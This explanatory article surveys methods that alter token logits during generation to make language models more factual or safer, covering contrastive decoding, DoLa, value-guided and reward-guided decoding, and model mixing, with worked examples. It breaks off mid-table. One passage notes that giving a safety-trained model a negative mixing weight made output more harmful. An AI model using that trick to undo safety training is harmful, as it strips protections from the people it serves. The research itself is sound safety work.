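# Changing token logits during generation to make language models more factual or safer

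## Tokens, logits and how generation can be altered

A large language model writes text one small piece, or token, at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next, converts the scores into probabilities and picks one token. Since about 2020 researchers have developed methods that adjust these scores before the model picks, without changing the model itself. Two common aims are factuality, meaning fewer false statements, and safety, which usually means refusing requests for harmful help or avoiding abusive language. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, attributes the appeal of these methods mostly to the fact that they avoid retraining, which takes a great deal of computing for a model with tens of billions of parameters, and carry over to most models of the same general design.

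### From text to probabilities

The pieces are tokens: words, parts of words, punctuation marks. A model's vocabulary is a fixed list of tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out the computation in a tutorial. A tokenizer cuts the text so far into tokens. The network passes these through many layers and ends with a list of numbers, the hidden vector h, which condenses the whole text up to that point. A last matrix holds one row of learned numbers, w, for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a token's row by the hidden vector and adding a learned constant b gives that token's raw score, its logit z:

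z = w · h + b

Logits can be negative and need not sum to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

p(token) = exp(z of that token) / sum of exp(z) over all tokens

In Hydari and Iqbal's example, a customer-service program receives the text "refund order please" and has four possible next steps: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, or deny the request. Their logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, which softmax converts to probabilities of 0.64, 0.20, 0.14 and 0.02.

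Token probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the numerator and denominator of the softmax grow by the same factor. If one token's logit is 1 higher than another's, that token is about 2.7 times as probable, whatever the other logits are.

Decoding is the step that picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the program in the example would still deny the request about twice in a hundred runs. Temperature is a number that divides all the logits before softmax. In the example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the top option's probability to 0.87, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.45. Two other common settings discard unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group whose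 probabilities add up to at least p.

The model then adds the chosen token to the text and computes new logits that depend on it. A small change at one step can therefore change everything after it. Hydari and Iqbal trace how a single different token can lead to a different search query or code edit.

### Where else one could intervene

Retraining changes the model's parameters, which shifts its behaviour on all inputs until it is trained again. Prompting changes only the input text. It takes few resources, but the control is indirect because the model may not follow the instruction.

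One way to alter generation is to edit the model's hidden states. *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) describes the standard method, which runs the model on prompts that show a trait and prompts that show its opposite, averages the internal activations for each set, and subtracts one average from the other to get a direction v. During generation, the method adds a multiple of v to the hidden state h at a chosen layer, giving h + αv. The change then passes through the remaining layers, so its effect on any particular token is hard to predict. A change to the logits comes after the last layer, so its effect at that step can be calculated directly.

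Surveys differ on how much access to a model is needed to change its logits. *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* classes decoding methods as black-box methods, suited to models available only through a company's interface. Pan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models*, warn that methods acting during decoding often need the model's internals. The second view seems closer to the truth for logit changes, which do not require the weights but do require scores for a large part of the vocabulary at every step. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) notes that the interface's operator often runs such algorithms itself and leaves users a few settings to adjust.

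### One template, several signals

Nearly all the methods fit a single line:

new logits = old logits + strength × control signal

The control signal is one number per token, positive for tokens to favour and negative for tokens to suppress. The user sets the signal's strength with a multiplier.

If three tokens have logits of 2.0, 1.5 and 0, softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. Adding a signal of −1, +1 and 0, scaled by a strength of 0.5, changes the logits to 1.5, 2.0 and 0, which swaps the first two probabilities. Greedy decoding then picks the second token instead of the first, while sampling still picks the first about 35% of the time. At a strength of 0.25, the first two tokens tie at 1.75, so any weaker setting changes the sampling probabilities but not the greedy choice.

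The methods differ mainly in where the signal comes from:

- An earlier layer of the same model: compare the final scores with those readable partway through the network, as in DoLa, a method for factuality.
- A second model: compare the model with a weaker, a toxic or a safety-trained one, as DExperts and SafeDecoding do in different ways.
- A second prompt: run the same model on the same question under another instruction. Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *ROSE Doesn't Do That*, use a "reverse" prompt that invites harmful answers, and subtract.
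- A reward scorer: a separate model rates possible continuations and the rating moves the logits, as in reward-augmented decoding.
- A table of word statistics: An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, count which tokens mark out, say, polite writing, and add a constant to the most typical candidates.

The last of these signals is a table fixed before generation starts, so a token's entry is the same in every sentence. The other signals depend on the text so far and require extra computation at each step.

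### Contrastive decoding

Much of this literature takes its formula from contrastive decoding, which Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, proposed as a way to get better prose out of an ordinary model. (DExperts had used closely related arithmetic in 2021, with auxiliary models trained on toxic and non-toxic text.) Safety was not the aim. Li and colleagues started from the observation that the faults of large models, such as repetition and incoherence, are worse in small ones. A token that both models like may be a symptom of the shared fault, while a token that the large model rates much higher than the small one probably reflects something the large model has learned and the small one has not. So they ran both, for instance a 13-billion-parameter model as "expert" and a 125-million-parameter model from the same family as "amateur", and scored each token by the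 difference:

score = log p(large model) − log p(small model)

In their illustration, the correct next token was the year "1961", but the large model gave it a probability of just 0.1. Much of the remaining probability went to repetitive choices such as "Hawaii" and "Honolulu". Scoring tokens by difference ranked "1961" above those choices.

The difference alone is a bad way to choose tokens, though, because it measures the ratio between two probabilities and ignores how large either of them is. In the same illustration, the large model gave the absurd token "Net-Message" a probability of 3 in a billion, and the small model gave it 8 in a hundred trillion. The large model's probability was tens of thousands of times higher, so "Net-Message" got the best score of all, 10.6. Vocabularies contain thousands of such tokens, and the ratio between two tiny probabilities can be huge by chance. The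 method in *PromptCD* (2026), which contrasts two prompts, has the same problem and uses the same remedy as Li and colleagues.

The opposite failure also occurs. After the fragment "unic", both models gave the correct ending, "orn", a probability near 0.99. Because the models agreed, the ending's score was close to zero and lower than that of bad continuations.

The plausibility cut fixes both problems. Before comparing scores, Li and colleagues discard every token whose probability under the large model is less than 0.1 times that of the top token. This removes "Net-Message". After "unic", it leaves only "orn", which is then chosen despite its poor score. In terms of logits, the cut keeps tokens within 2.3 of the highest logit. All three tokens in the worked example above would pass, but a cut at 0.2 would remove the third.

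When Li and colleagues removed the cut, the generated text became much worse. MAUVE, which measures how closely a set of generated texts resembles human writing (1 is the best score), fell from 0.92 to 0.01. Perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability, rose from about 18 to about 200,000.

The cut also limits what even a strong signal can do. If the top token holds more than about 91 percent of the probability, the others together hold less than a tenth of its share, so none of them can pass a cut of 0.1. The model then writes its first choice regardless of the signal. This is useful for "unicorn", but it also means the signal cannot change the token when the model is confidently wrong or about to help with something harmful with the same confidence.

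Human raters judging coherence preferred text from contrastive decoding to text from nucleus sampling (also called top-p) 2.6 times as often as the reverse. *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (Su and Xu, 2022) soon compared it with contrastive search, which needs one model and penalises tokens too similar to the text so far. Four graders preferred contrastive search by about two to one on 150 prompts, even though contrastive decoding scored better on MAUVE, an automatic metric. Automatic scores should therefore not be readily taken as proof of quality. The result also needs some caution because Su had helped to develop contrastive search.

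Later work suggests that some of the gains may come from the cut rather than the contrast. Removing unlikely tokens makes sampling behave more like greedy decoding, and that alone often improves accuracy on questions with one right answer. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) argues this for models that handle images as well as text, where earlier papers had reported that contrastive methods reduce false descriptions. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) tests this directly by comparing sampling with the cut but no contrast against greedy decoding and the full method.

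For text, the evidence points partly the other way. In *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, O'Brien and Lewis (2023) tested the cut alone on school mathematics problems. It helped when they sampled a single answer, but not when they sampled many and took the majority answer, where the full method still helped. I don't think this settles the question for factuality or safety, which are tested differently.

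### Two ways to subtract a reference

Write z for the model's logits and z_ref for those of the reference, whether that is a small model, a toxic one or the same model under another prompt. Two formulas are in common use, and they look more alike than they are. Zhong and colleagues compute

z − α × z_ref

and so do Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*. O'Brien and Lewis put an extra factor in front:

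(1 + α) × z − α × z_ref

*Trusting Your Evidence* (2023) uses the same form for a model that reads a document, and the reference is the same model without the document. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) combines this form with the plausibility cut. Papers use the Greek letters differently. Here α is the strength, but Li and colleagues use α for the cut, and O'Brien and Lewis follow them and write the strength as β.

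The difference shows when the reference agrees completely with the model. There is then nothing to correct, and a sensible method should do nothing. For the three tokens with logits 2.0, 1.5 and 0, softmax gives:

| Strength α | z − α × z_ref | (1 + α) × z − α × z_ref |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57, 0.35, 0.08 | 0.57, 0.35, 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.47, 0.36, 0.17 | 0.57, 0.35, 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.57, 0.35, 0.08 |

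When the two sets of logits are identical, the plain formula leaves (1 − α) × z. At α = 0.5, this has the same effect as doubling the temperature. At α = 1, every logit is zero, so sampling from the full vocabulary produces random text. Above 1, the order reverses and the least likely token becomes the most likely. In the same case, the formula with the leading factor returns z for every α. It can be rearranged as z + α × (z − z_ref), which is the common template with the difference between the two sets of logits as its signal.

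Complete agreement is an extreme case, but near agreement is common, because much of any answer consists of tokens that almost any model would choose. A reversed safety prompt, for example, may hardly affect the answer to a question about geography. Greedy decoding, which Zhong and colleagues use, gives some protection because flattening the probabilities does not change the most likely token as long as α stays below 1. Their published pseudocode has no plausibility cut. Hu and colleagues found that answer quality collapsed at α = 1 with the plain formula, which is consistent with the algebra.

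Original contrastive decoding is the plain formula at α = 1, because a log-probability differs from a logit only by a constant shared by all tokens. The cut keeps it usable. When Li and colleagues used one model in both roles, they got repetitive rather than random text. This does not conflict with the table, because they kept the cut and used beam search, which follows several promising continuations at once instead of drawing tokens at random.

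O'Brien and Lewis added the leading factor to separate the strength of the contrast from the overall scale of the logits, so that strength and temperature could be adjusted separately. The factor also keeps the model's own probability in the score, so absurd tokens start with a much lower score. With the figures for "Net-Message", the strength would have to reach about 1.6 before that token overtook one to which both models gave a probability of 0.1. O'Brien and Lewis mostly used a strength of 0.5 and also kept the cut.

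Their results also show that the choice of target matters. With a 65-billion-parameter model, contrastive decoding at that strength raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 51.0 to 56.8 percent but lowered accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, from 72.2 to 69.9 percent. A small model seems to be a better stand-in for careless reasoning than for false belief.

Every control signal is a stand-in of this kind, and the algebra doesn't show whether it is a good one. Experiments have to show whether a method reaches the target its designers chose, and how much it harms everything else the model does. They also have to show whether the method can work for another target without a new signal, since the main objection to these methods is that each serves an aim fixed in advance.

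## What theory says a change of logits can achieve

Adding the right number to each logit can produce any next-token probabilities whatsoever. Suppose a model gives the possible tokens probabilities p, and someone would rather have probabilities q over the same tokens. The control signal that gets there is, for each token,

signal = log(q / p)

Adding log q − log p to each token's logit changes the token probabilities from p to q. Each logit equals log p plus a constant that all tokens share, so the addition leaves log q plus the same constant, which cancels in softmax. The three tokens in the earlier example have probabilities of about 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. Adding −1.75, −1.25 and 2.33 to their logits changes these to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Adding minus infinity to a token's logit reduces its probability to zero. log p is always finite because softmax gives every token a probability above zero.

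Changing the logits can also produce any distribution over whole answers, provided the signal added at each step can depend on the text so far. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the text before it. Any distribution over answers therefore breaks down into next-token distributions, and the signal can reproduce each of them. Methods that use a plausibility cut or a fixed table of word statistics can produce only some of these distributions.

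This formula is of limited use because it contains q. Anyone who could compute q could sample from it directly, without the original model. In practice, people can specify what they want only by judging finished answers, for example as true or false, or as safe or unsafe. The hard part is turning these judgements into a number for each possible next token.

### The ideal signal

Researchers usually express the aim as a reward, a number r(y) for each finished answer y that is higher for better answers. Maximising the reward alone works badly because every reward is an imperfect measure. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, describe how a model that drifts too far from its starting point exploits the reward's flaws and loses coherence. The standard objective therefore charges for departures from the original model:

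expected reward − β × KL(π, p)

Here p is the original model's distribution over answers and π is the new one. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/p) over answers drawn from π. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The regularisation strength β sets how heavily this divergence is penalised, so a small β means strong steering.

Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, give the well-known solution, in which ∝ means "proportional to":

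π*(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

To see why, let Z be the sum of p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all answers. The objective then equals β log Z − β × KL(π, π*). Only the KL term depends on π, and it is zero when π equals π*.

This is a formula for whole answers, while decoding needs one for tokens. Take all the answers that begin with a given text and add up their probabilities under π*. Do the same for the answers that begin with that text plus one more token, and divide the second sum by the first. The result is

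new p(token) ∝ p(token) × V(text so far + token)

where V is the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the original model might finish the answer from there. V is a value function, and the ideal control signal is log V. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, present this as a known result and point out a practical advantage. The average runs over continuations by the original model, which never changes, so a network that learns to predict V has a fixed target.

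The regularisation strength β also changes what the signal rewards. When β is large, β × log V is close to the average reward of the continuations. When β is close to zero, it approaches the reward of the best continuation, however rare. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) proposes scoring partial texts by their best completion, which corresponds to a β close to zero. This score is sensible if a search can find that completion, but poor if the model generating the text would almost never write it.

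### A two-step example

Suppose a model writes two-token answers. The first token is A or B, each with probability 0.5. Answers that start with A are safe 10% of the time, and those that start with B are safe 90% of the time. The aim is to keep only the safe answers, in their original proportions.

The factor exp(r/β) then becomes 1 for safe answers and 0 for unsafe ones, and V is the probability that the model finishes safely, which is 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B. Multiplying these values by each token's original probability of 0.5 and rescaling gives A a new probability of 0.1. This puts A's logit 2.2 below B's at the first step, before anything unsafe has appeared.

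A filter that acts only at the unsafe token leaves the probability of A at 0.5. Every answer is now safe, but safe answers that begin with A rise from 5% of the output to 50%, even though the original model rarely finished well after starting with A. The filter also changes the output distribution more than necessary. Its divergence from the original distribution is 1.20, while conditioning on safety also makes every answer safe with a divergence of only 0.69.

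With an imperfect filter, the choice of first token also affects safety. Suppose the filter only divides the odds of an unsafe ending by ten. Then about 47% of answers starting with A are still unsafe, compared with 1% of those starting with B. If the first token is still A half the time, 24% of all answers are unsafe. If an earlier signal has reduced the probability of A to 10%, about 6% are.

### Controlled Decoding and its objective

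Computing V exactly is impractical for a real model because it requires averaging over every possible continuation. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a separate network, called a prefix scorer, to estimate a value. The scorer reads the prompt and the answer so far and predicts how the answer will turn out. At each step, the method multiplies the scorer's output for each candidate token by the steering strength λ and adds the result to that token's logit.

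Their objective differs from the one above in a way that is easy to miss. At each step, it weighs the expected improvement in value against the divergence of the next-token distribution alone:

λ × expected gain in value − KL for the next token

The value here is the plain expected reward if the original model finishes the answer. Mudgal and colleagues prove that the unique best choice is

new p(token) ∝ p(token) × exp(λ × expected reward)

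When λ equals 1/β, this is the exponential of an average, whereas the ideal signal for whole answers uses the average of an exponential. They differ because the tokenwise objective evaluates each choice as if steering stopped right after it. Mudgal and colleagues call the tokenwise objective more restrictive than the whole-answer objective.

In the two-step example, with a reward of 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one, the two signals give A these probabilities:

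| β | Ideal signal, log V | Expected reward / β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.0003 |

At mild strengths, the ideal signal and expected reward nearly agree. At high strengths, the ideal signal lowers the probability of A only to 0.10, because steering at the second step can still produce a safe ending after A. Expected reward leaves out that later steering, so it drives the probability of A towards zero. This distorts the output more than the whole-answer objective would, though someone worried only about A might welcome it.

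The expected reward can also favour the wrong token. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, going left always earns 0.1, while going right earns 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing. The expected rewards are 0.1 and 0.05, so Controlled Decoding favours left, more strongly as β shrinks. The ideal signal instead uses the average of exp(r/β), which at β = 0.1 is about 2.7 for left and 1,100 for right. Right is the better choice because steering at the next step can select the branch that earns 1.

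This kind of reversal can happen only when rewards have at least three levels. If every answer is either right or wrong, both signals rise with the probability of a right answer, so they rank tokens in the same order. They then differ only in how much they change the logits, and a carefully chosen strength can partly correct for that difference.

Zhou and colleagues got results consistent with this theory when they steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on school mathematics problems, where answers are right or wrong. Accuracy was 69.1% without steering, 77.8% with the expected-reward signal and 78.4% with their own method, Q♯, which uses the ideal formula. The two methods differed much more in divergence, which was 6.39 with the expected-reward signal and 2.65 with Q♯. On harder competition problems, the expected-reward signal lowered accuracy slightly, from 25.4% to 24.9%, while Q♯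 raised it to 27.1%.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the formula, because Q♯ also gathers new training text from the steered model and learns the whole distribution of rewards rather than only the mean. In separate tests on held-out school-type problems, each of those choices added about one percentage point, more than the 0.6-point gap between the two methods. The difference in divergence is too large to dismiss on these grounds. Zhou and colleagues also used a 1-billion-parameter value network to steer a 70-billion-parameter model, raising its accuracy on competition problems from 60.6% to 63.1%. A useful value function can therefore be much smaller than the model it steers, at least for mathematics.

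### How well can a network learn the value?

Mudgal and colleagues train the prefix scorer in two ways. The first, taken from an earlier method called FUDGE, has the original model write complete answers, scores them, and trains the prefix scorer to predict each answer's score from every partial version of it. The second, CD-Q, trains the prefix scorer so that its score for a text equals the average of its scores after each possible next token. CD-Q can learn from text that the original model didn't write, but it still needs that model's next-token probabilities.

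The guarantee covers the FUDGE version. The reward of a single finished answer is a noisy estimate of a partial text's expected reward, but the errors average out, so training moves the network in the right direction on average. The network's predictions therefore converge to the true expected reward if the loss is smooth, has bounded gradients and satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, a condition that prevents training from settling on a poor solution. Large neural networks may not meet this last condition.

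The guarantee is also limited to text from the original model. Once steering begins, the scorer has to rate text that the original model might rarely write, and Zhou and colleagues point out that nothing ensures that these ratings are accurate. They therefore collect more training text from the steered model.

In Mudgal and colleagues' experiments with a small version of Google's PaLM 2 model, the benefit of token-by-token control depended on the reward. When the reward was the length of the answer, token-by-token control gave a better balance of reward and divergence than several methods that retrain the model. It gave little improvement when the reward measured helpfulness and harmlessness. The scorers agreed with human preferences in about 63% of test cases, compared with 71% for the reward model used to train them. A noisy value function seems a likely reason for the weak result, though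 the experiment doesn't establish this.

For helpfulness and harmlessness, control in blocks worked much better than changing the logits. The original model writes several short continuations, and the same value function is used to choose one. This leaves the logits alone, so its success is not evidence for changing them. Neither method matched writing many complete answers and keeping the one with the highest reward.

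Small errors in a value function can also add up over a long answer. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a model that writes the letters a, b and c at random, with the aim of avoiding c. If the estimated value is exact except that it is 10% too high whenever the latest letter is a, each step picks a with probability 0.524 instead of 0.5. The difference is hard to notice after ten letters. After 10,000 letters, the expected number of a's is about 5,240 instead of 5,000, nearly five standard deviations too many, so the text is almost always recognisably different from what the target distribution would produce. The model still never writes a c, but the error distorts the mix of a's and b's.

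Another of their examples is a value function that is accurate but one step late. It rates the text as it stood before the latest token, so every candidate token gets the same score and the steering has no effect. A classifier that detects a bad sentence only once it is complete has a similar defect.

Rohatgi and colleagues propose letting the program delete tokens and try again. This reaches the target distribution if the errors stay within a fixed factor and the reward for finished answers is exact. The running time grows with the cube of the answer's length, or with its square after a refinement. The method does more than change logits, since ordinary decoding never deletes a token.

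They also show that errors do not compound when the estimate is the exact value function for some other target. Steering then reaches that slightly wrong target exactly. The ratio between a retrained model's probabilities and the original's is one such estimate, because adding its logarithm to the original logits reproduces the retrained model. Contrasts between models become useful when someone scales that logarithm or applies it to another model, but the property then generally fails.

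### ARGS: using an ordinary reward model

One can also skip the value function. In Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, the steering comes from a reward model of the ordinary kind, trained on pairs of complete responses to give the one that people preferred a higher score. At each step the program takes the 10 or 40 most probable tokens, appends each in turn to the text so far, and computes

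score = model's output for the token + w × reward of the resulting partial text

It then picks the highest score or samples from the scores. The weight w is the steering strength.

The formula looks almost the same as Controlled Decoding's, but it replaces the value function, which estimates how good the finished answer will be, with a reward model that rates an unfinished text as if it were a full response. In the two-step example, A and B might both be innocuous words that get the same rating, in which case A's probability stays at 0.5. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) raises this objection to ARGS and suggests also training the reward model on partial texts, each labelled as preferred or not according to the full response it came from. The resulting scores are closer to a value function because they reflect how texts in the preference data tend to continue.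 They would match V only if the model continued texts in the same way as the data and the reward were on the right scale.

Khanov and colleagues nonetheless got better scores with the simple rule. On a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, ARGS raised a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model's average reward by 19.56% over greedy decoding. The scores came from the same reward model that steered the text, so this mostly shows that steering raised the reward it was meant to raise. GPT-4, used as an outside judge, rated ARGS at least as good as greedy decoding in 64.33% of comparisons and at least as good as top-k sampling in 54.33%. Both figures count ties in favour of ARGS, so the result against top-k sampling is weak evidence of an advantage.

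The average reward rose with w up to a point and then fell, even though w multiplies that reward. Khanov and colleagues suggest that a large weight favours short-term gains at the expense of the whole answer, as one would expect from a score that does not account for later tokens. High weights also made the text less coherent. With ten candidates on a 2.7-billion-parameter model, computing the rewards made generation take about 1.9 times as long.

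### Mixing models that have already been trained

If a model has reached the optimum π* for some reward r, then log(π*/p), where p is the original model, equals r/β plus a constant for each prompt. The reward can therefore be computed, up to that constant, from the logits of the two models, without a separate scorer.

Liu and colleagues use this to change the regularisation strength after training. Suppose a model was trained with strength β, and its developers now want to know how it would behave with β/λ. For whole answers the solution is exact:

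p(y) × (π*(y)/p(y))^λ, rescaled to sum to 1

Setting λ to 0 gives back the original model and 1 gives the trained model. Values above 1 extrapolate to stronger training than actually took place. The method, decoding-time realignment, applies the same idea to each token by mixing logits:

λ × trained logits + (1 − λ) × original logits

This is the common template again, with the difference between the trained and original logits as the signal and λ as its strength.

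The token version is only an approximation unless λ is 0 or 1. It is good near the trained model (λ = 1) but can be poor far from it. The exact formula rescales once, over all complete answers, while the token formula rescales at every step. The results differ because raising probabilities to a power before adding up the continuations is not the same as adding them up first. In the two-step example, a model trained at β = 1 chooses A with probability 0.32. Doubling the steering (λ = 2) by mixing logits lowers this to 0.17, while the exact value is 0.20. At λ = 5, mixing gives 0.02 and the exact value is 0.11.

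Liu and colleagues compared mixed models with models retrained at the corresponding strengths. On summarisation, the two generally performed alike, as judged by a larger model, even for some values of λ above 1. In other examples, extrapolation broke down when λ was too large. Asked to rewrite a list of arguments without adding anything, a model with λ near zero invented material, one with λ = 2 produced a faithful text, and one with λ = 5 copied the arguments word for word and added stray fragments. The method doubles decoding time and memory, so Liu and colleagues also recommend it as a low-compute way to find a good strength before retraining.

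Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, extend the argument to several rewards. Suppose one model has been trained to be helpful and another to be harmless, both from the same starting model and with the same β. Each has the form p × exp(r/β), with its own reward. Raising the models' probabilities to powers w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1, and multiplying the results, gives

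p × exp((w₁r₁ + w₂r₂)/β)

before rescaling. This is the optimum for the weighted reward. In terms of logits, it means taking a weighted average, and users can choose the weights at the moment of use.

This result requires each model to be the actual optimum for its reward and all the models to share the same starting model. They must also share a vocabulary to be mixed token by token. If they were trained with different values of β, the mixture is still optimal, but for different weights from those the user chose.

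The choice of penalty also matters. The Kullback–Leibler divergence leads to averaged logits, and other penalties lead to other formulas. Shi and colleagues prove that some penalties rule out any general method. Without a penalty that keeps every answer's probability above zero, a helpful model and a harmless model may each put all their probability on a single top-scoring answer. Their outputs then give no information about which of the remaining answers would be a good compromise.

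Shi and colleagues also prove that, among all answers that reach some level of weighted reward, the one with the highest score under their formula is the most probable under the starting model. The user cannot set that level, and the theorem applies to a search over complete answers. The actual program picks tokens one at a time, which they acknowledge may make the results worse. For models that fall short of their optimum, they bound the loss by 2 × exp(C) × L, where L is the largest error in the log-probability of any complete answer and C limits how far the models have moved from the starting model. An error of 0.01 per token could add up to 5 over 500 tokens, so the bound guarantees a small loss only when the models are very close to optimal.

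The method can work outside these assumptions, though not reliably. Shi and colleagues combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter chat models, which did not all start from the same model. With weights of 0.75, 0.1 and 0.15, the mixture scored 45.12 on a coding test, against 41.68 for the coding model alone, and its score on a test of toxic output fell from 5 to 0.58. With nearly equal weights, the coding score dropped to 21.95, lower than that of any of the three models. The weights can also be negative. Giving a safety-trained model a weight of −1 and its partner a weight of 2 made the output more harmful, because a negative weight steers the output away from what that model favours.

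### Steering just before the output layer

*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) showed that adding a vector to the last hidden state can produce only some of the changes that are possible when editing the logits directly. The output matrix W turns the added vector u into a logit change of W × u. A model might have 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary but only 4,096 numbers in its hidden vector. The possible changes then fill a space of at most 4,096 dimensions, and most ways of raising some tokens and lowering others lie outside it.

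In their set-up, u also depends only on the position in the answer, so the tenth token gets the same vector whatever the first nine were. Suppose that "yes" completes a harmful answer after A and a harmless one after B. The ideal signal would lower the logit of "yes" only after A, but a vector fixed by position must shift it equally in both cases. Entesari and colleagues conclude that this kind of steering generally cannot produce the ideal distribution, and they look for the closest one it can produce.

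The algorithm starts with zero vectors, generates several answers, and adjusts the vectors to favour tokens from the answers with above-average rewards. A penalty limits the change in token probabilities. A proof shows that this penalty closely follows the true divergence for small vectors, but not for large ones. Across four models of about 1 to 14 billion parameters, the method had the highest mean reward in six of seven settings. The mean reward is based on the best answer found so far, so some of the gain may come from the search itself.

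A full logit edit avoids both restrictions because it can set a separate number for each token after each possible text, but many existing methods use little of this freedom. When a method contrasts the same model under two prompts, both sets of logits come from the same output matrix W, so their difference is W times the difference between two hidden vectors. Apart from any plausibility cut, this is the same as adding a vector just before the output layer. The vector changes with the text, which removes the restriction to positions, but the limit on dimensions remains. The same is true of DoLa when it applies W to an earlier layer. Contrasts with a separate model and value functions that score each token individually don't have the limit on dimensions.

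### What the theory leaves open

A contrast is ideal only if the gap between the two sets of logits matches log V at every step, up to a constant and the chosen strength. The algebra of trained models can be used to work out when this might nearly hold. Shi and colleagues apply it to proxy-tuning, which takes the change that training makes to a small model's logits and adds it to a large model's logits. If the small model's training encoded the desired reward, the result is right for whole answers. It is right for single tokens only if the large model would also continue texts much as the small one would.

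No such argument covers contrasts with an early layer or with a prompt that invites harmful answers. The early layer has not been trained to be less truthful than the last one, and the prompt does not produce the original model's probabilities divided by the exponential of a safety reward. These references may still differ from the model in a useful direction, but that depends on what the particular model has learned and cannot be derived from the formula.

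One could test this directly for a few prompts by letting the model finish the answer many times from each of the leading candidate tokens, having the answers judged, and comparing the estimated values with the contrast. A hundred continuations per token would be enough to tell a 10% chance of a safe ending from a 90% chance, but far too few to measure a harm that occurs once in ten thousand answers. For factuality, the test would also need a reliable judge of what is true.

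## The developers' experiments on factuality

Developers usually test a method by running a model with and without it on the same questions and comparing the scores. The best-known factuality method tested this way is DoLa, short for "decoding by contrasting layers". *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) proposed comparing a model's last layer with one of its earlier layers, on the theory that facts enter the computation in the later layers. For example, when asked for the capital of Washington State, a model may rate "Seattle" highly at every layer because a well-known city fits the sentence, while "Olympia" becomes likely only in the last few layers.

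They looked for this pattern in LLaMA-7B, a 32-layer model released in 2023. For each token in about 3,250 news sentences, they found the layer whose predictions differed most from those of the last layer. This was layer 20 or higher 59% of the time for names of people, places and organisations, but only 22% of the time for other words, for which it was usually at the very bottom of the network. The model therefore seems to revise its predictions later for names than for ordinary words, though this doesn't establish that the late revisions are correct.

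### DoLa step by step

DoLa repeats these steps for every token:

1. Read out early layers. Each layer adds something to a running hidden vector, so the vector changes gradually. Multiplying it by the output matrix, which normally follows only the last layer, gives next-token probabilities for an earlier layer too. DoLa does this for the even-numbered layers within a chosen range.
2. Choose the early layer that differs most from the last one. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the two distributions, computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence of each from that average, and takes the mean of the two results.
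3. Apply the plausibility cut at 0.1.
4. Score each remaining token by log(last-layer probability / early-layer probability), and convert the scores to probabilities with softmax.
5. Lower the scores of tokens that have already appeared, using a repetition penalty of 1.2. Chuang and colleagues added this because DoLa tended to repeat sentences, especially in long chains of reasoning.

Suppose the two layers give these probabilities, and no other token passes the cut:

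| Token | Last layer | Early layer | Ratio | After DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| Olympia | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4 | 0.81 |
| An absurd token | 0.0005 | 0.00001 | 50 | 0 |

The cut removes every token below 0.05, including the absurd one. Applying softmax to the logarithms of the ratios divides each ratio by their sum, so Olympia gets 4/4.91, or about 0.81. Without the cut, the absurd token would get 91% of the probability shared among the three tokens.

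This is the plain subtraction formula with a fixed strength of 1. If Olympia had a probability of only 0.10 in the last layer and 0.02 in the early one, it would still pass the cut, and its ratio of 5 would raise its probability to 0.85. The model would then write a word that was only a fifth as likely as the alternative in the last layer. DoLa therefore depends heavily on the later layers changing the probabilities for the better.

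### Results on four LLaMA models

Chuang and colleagues tested LLaMA models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, none of them trained as chat assistants. The main test was TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. For its three multiple-choice measures, the program feeds in each supplied answer and adds up the scores of its tokens, so the model doesn't have to write anything. MC1 is the share of questions on which the best true answer scores highest, MC2 is the share of probability that goes to true answers, and MC3 is the share of true answers that score higher than every false one.

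They also had the models write answers to the same questions, which a fine-tuned GPT-3 model judged. FACTOR tests whether a model prefers the one true continuation of a passage to three false ones. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and GSM8K has school mathematics problems. The table gives percentages for ordinary decoding, then for DoLa:

| Test | 7B | 13B | 33B | 65B |
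|---|---|---|---|---|
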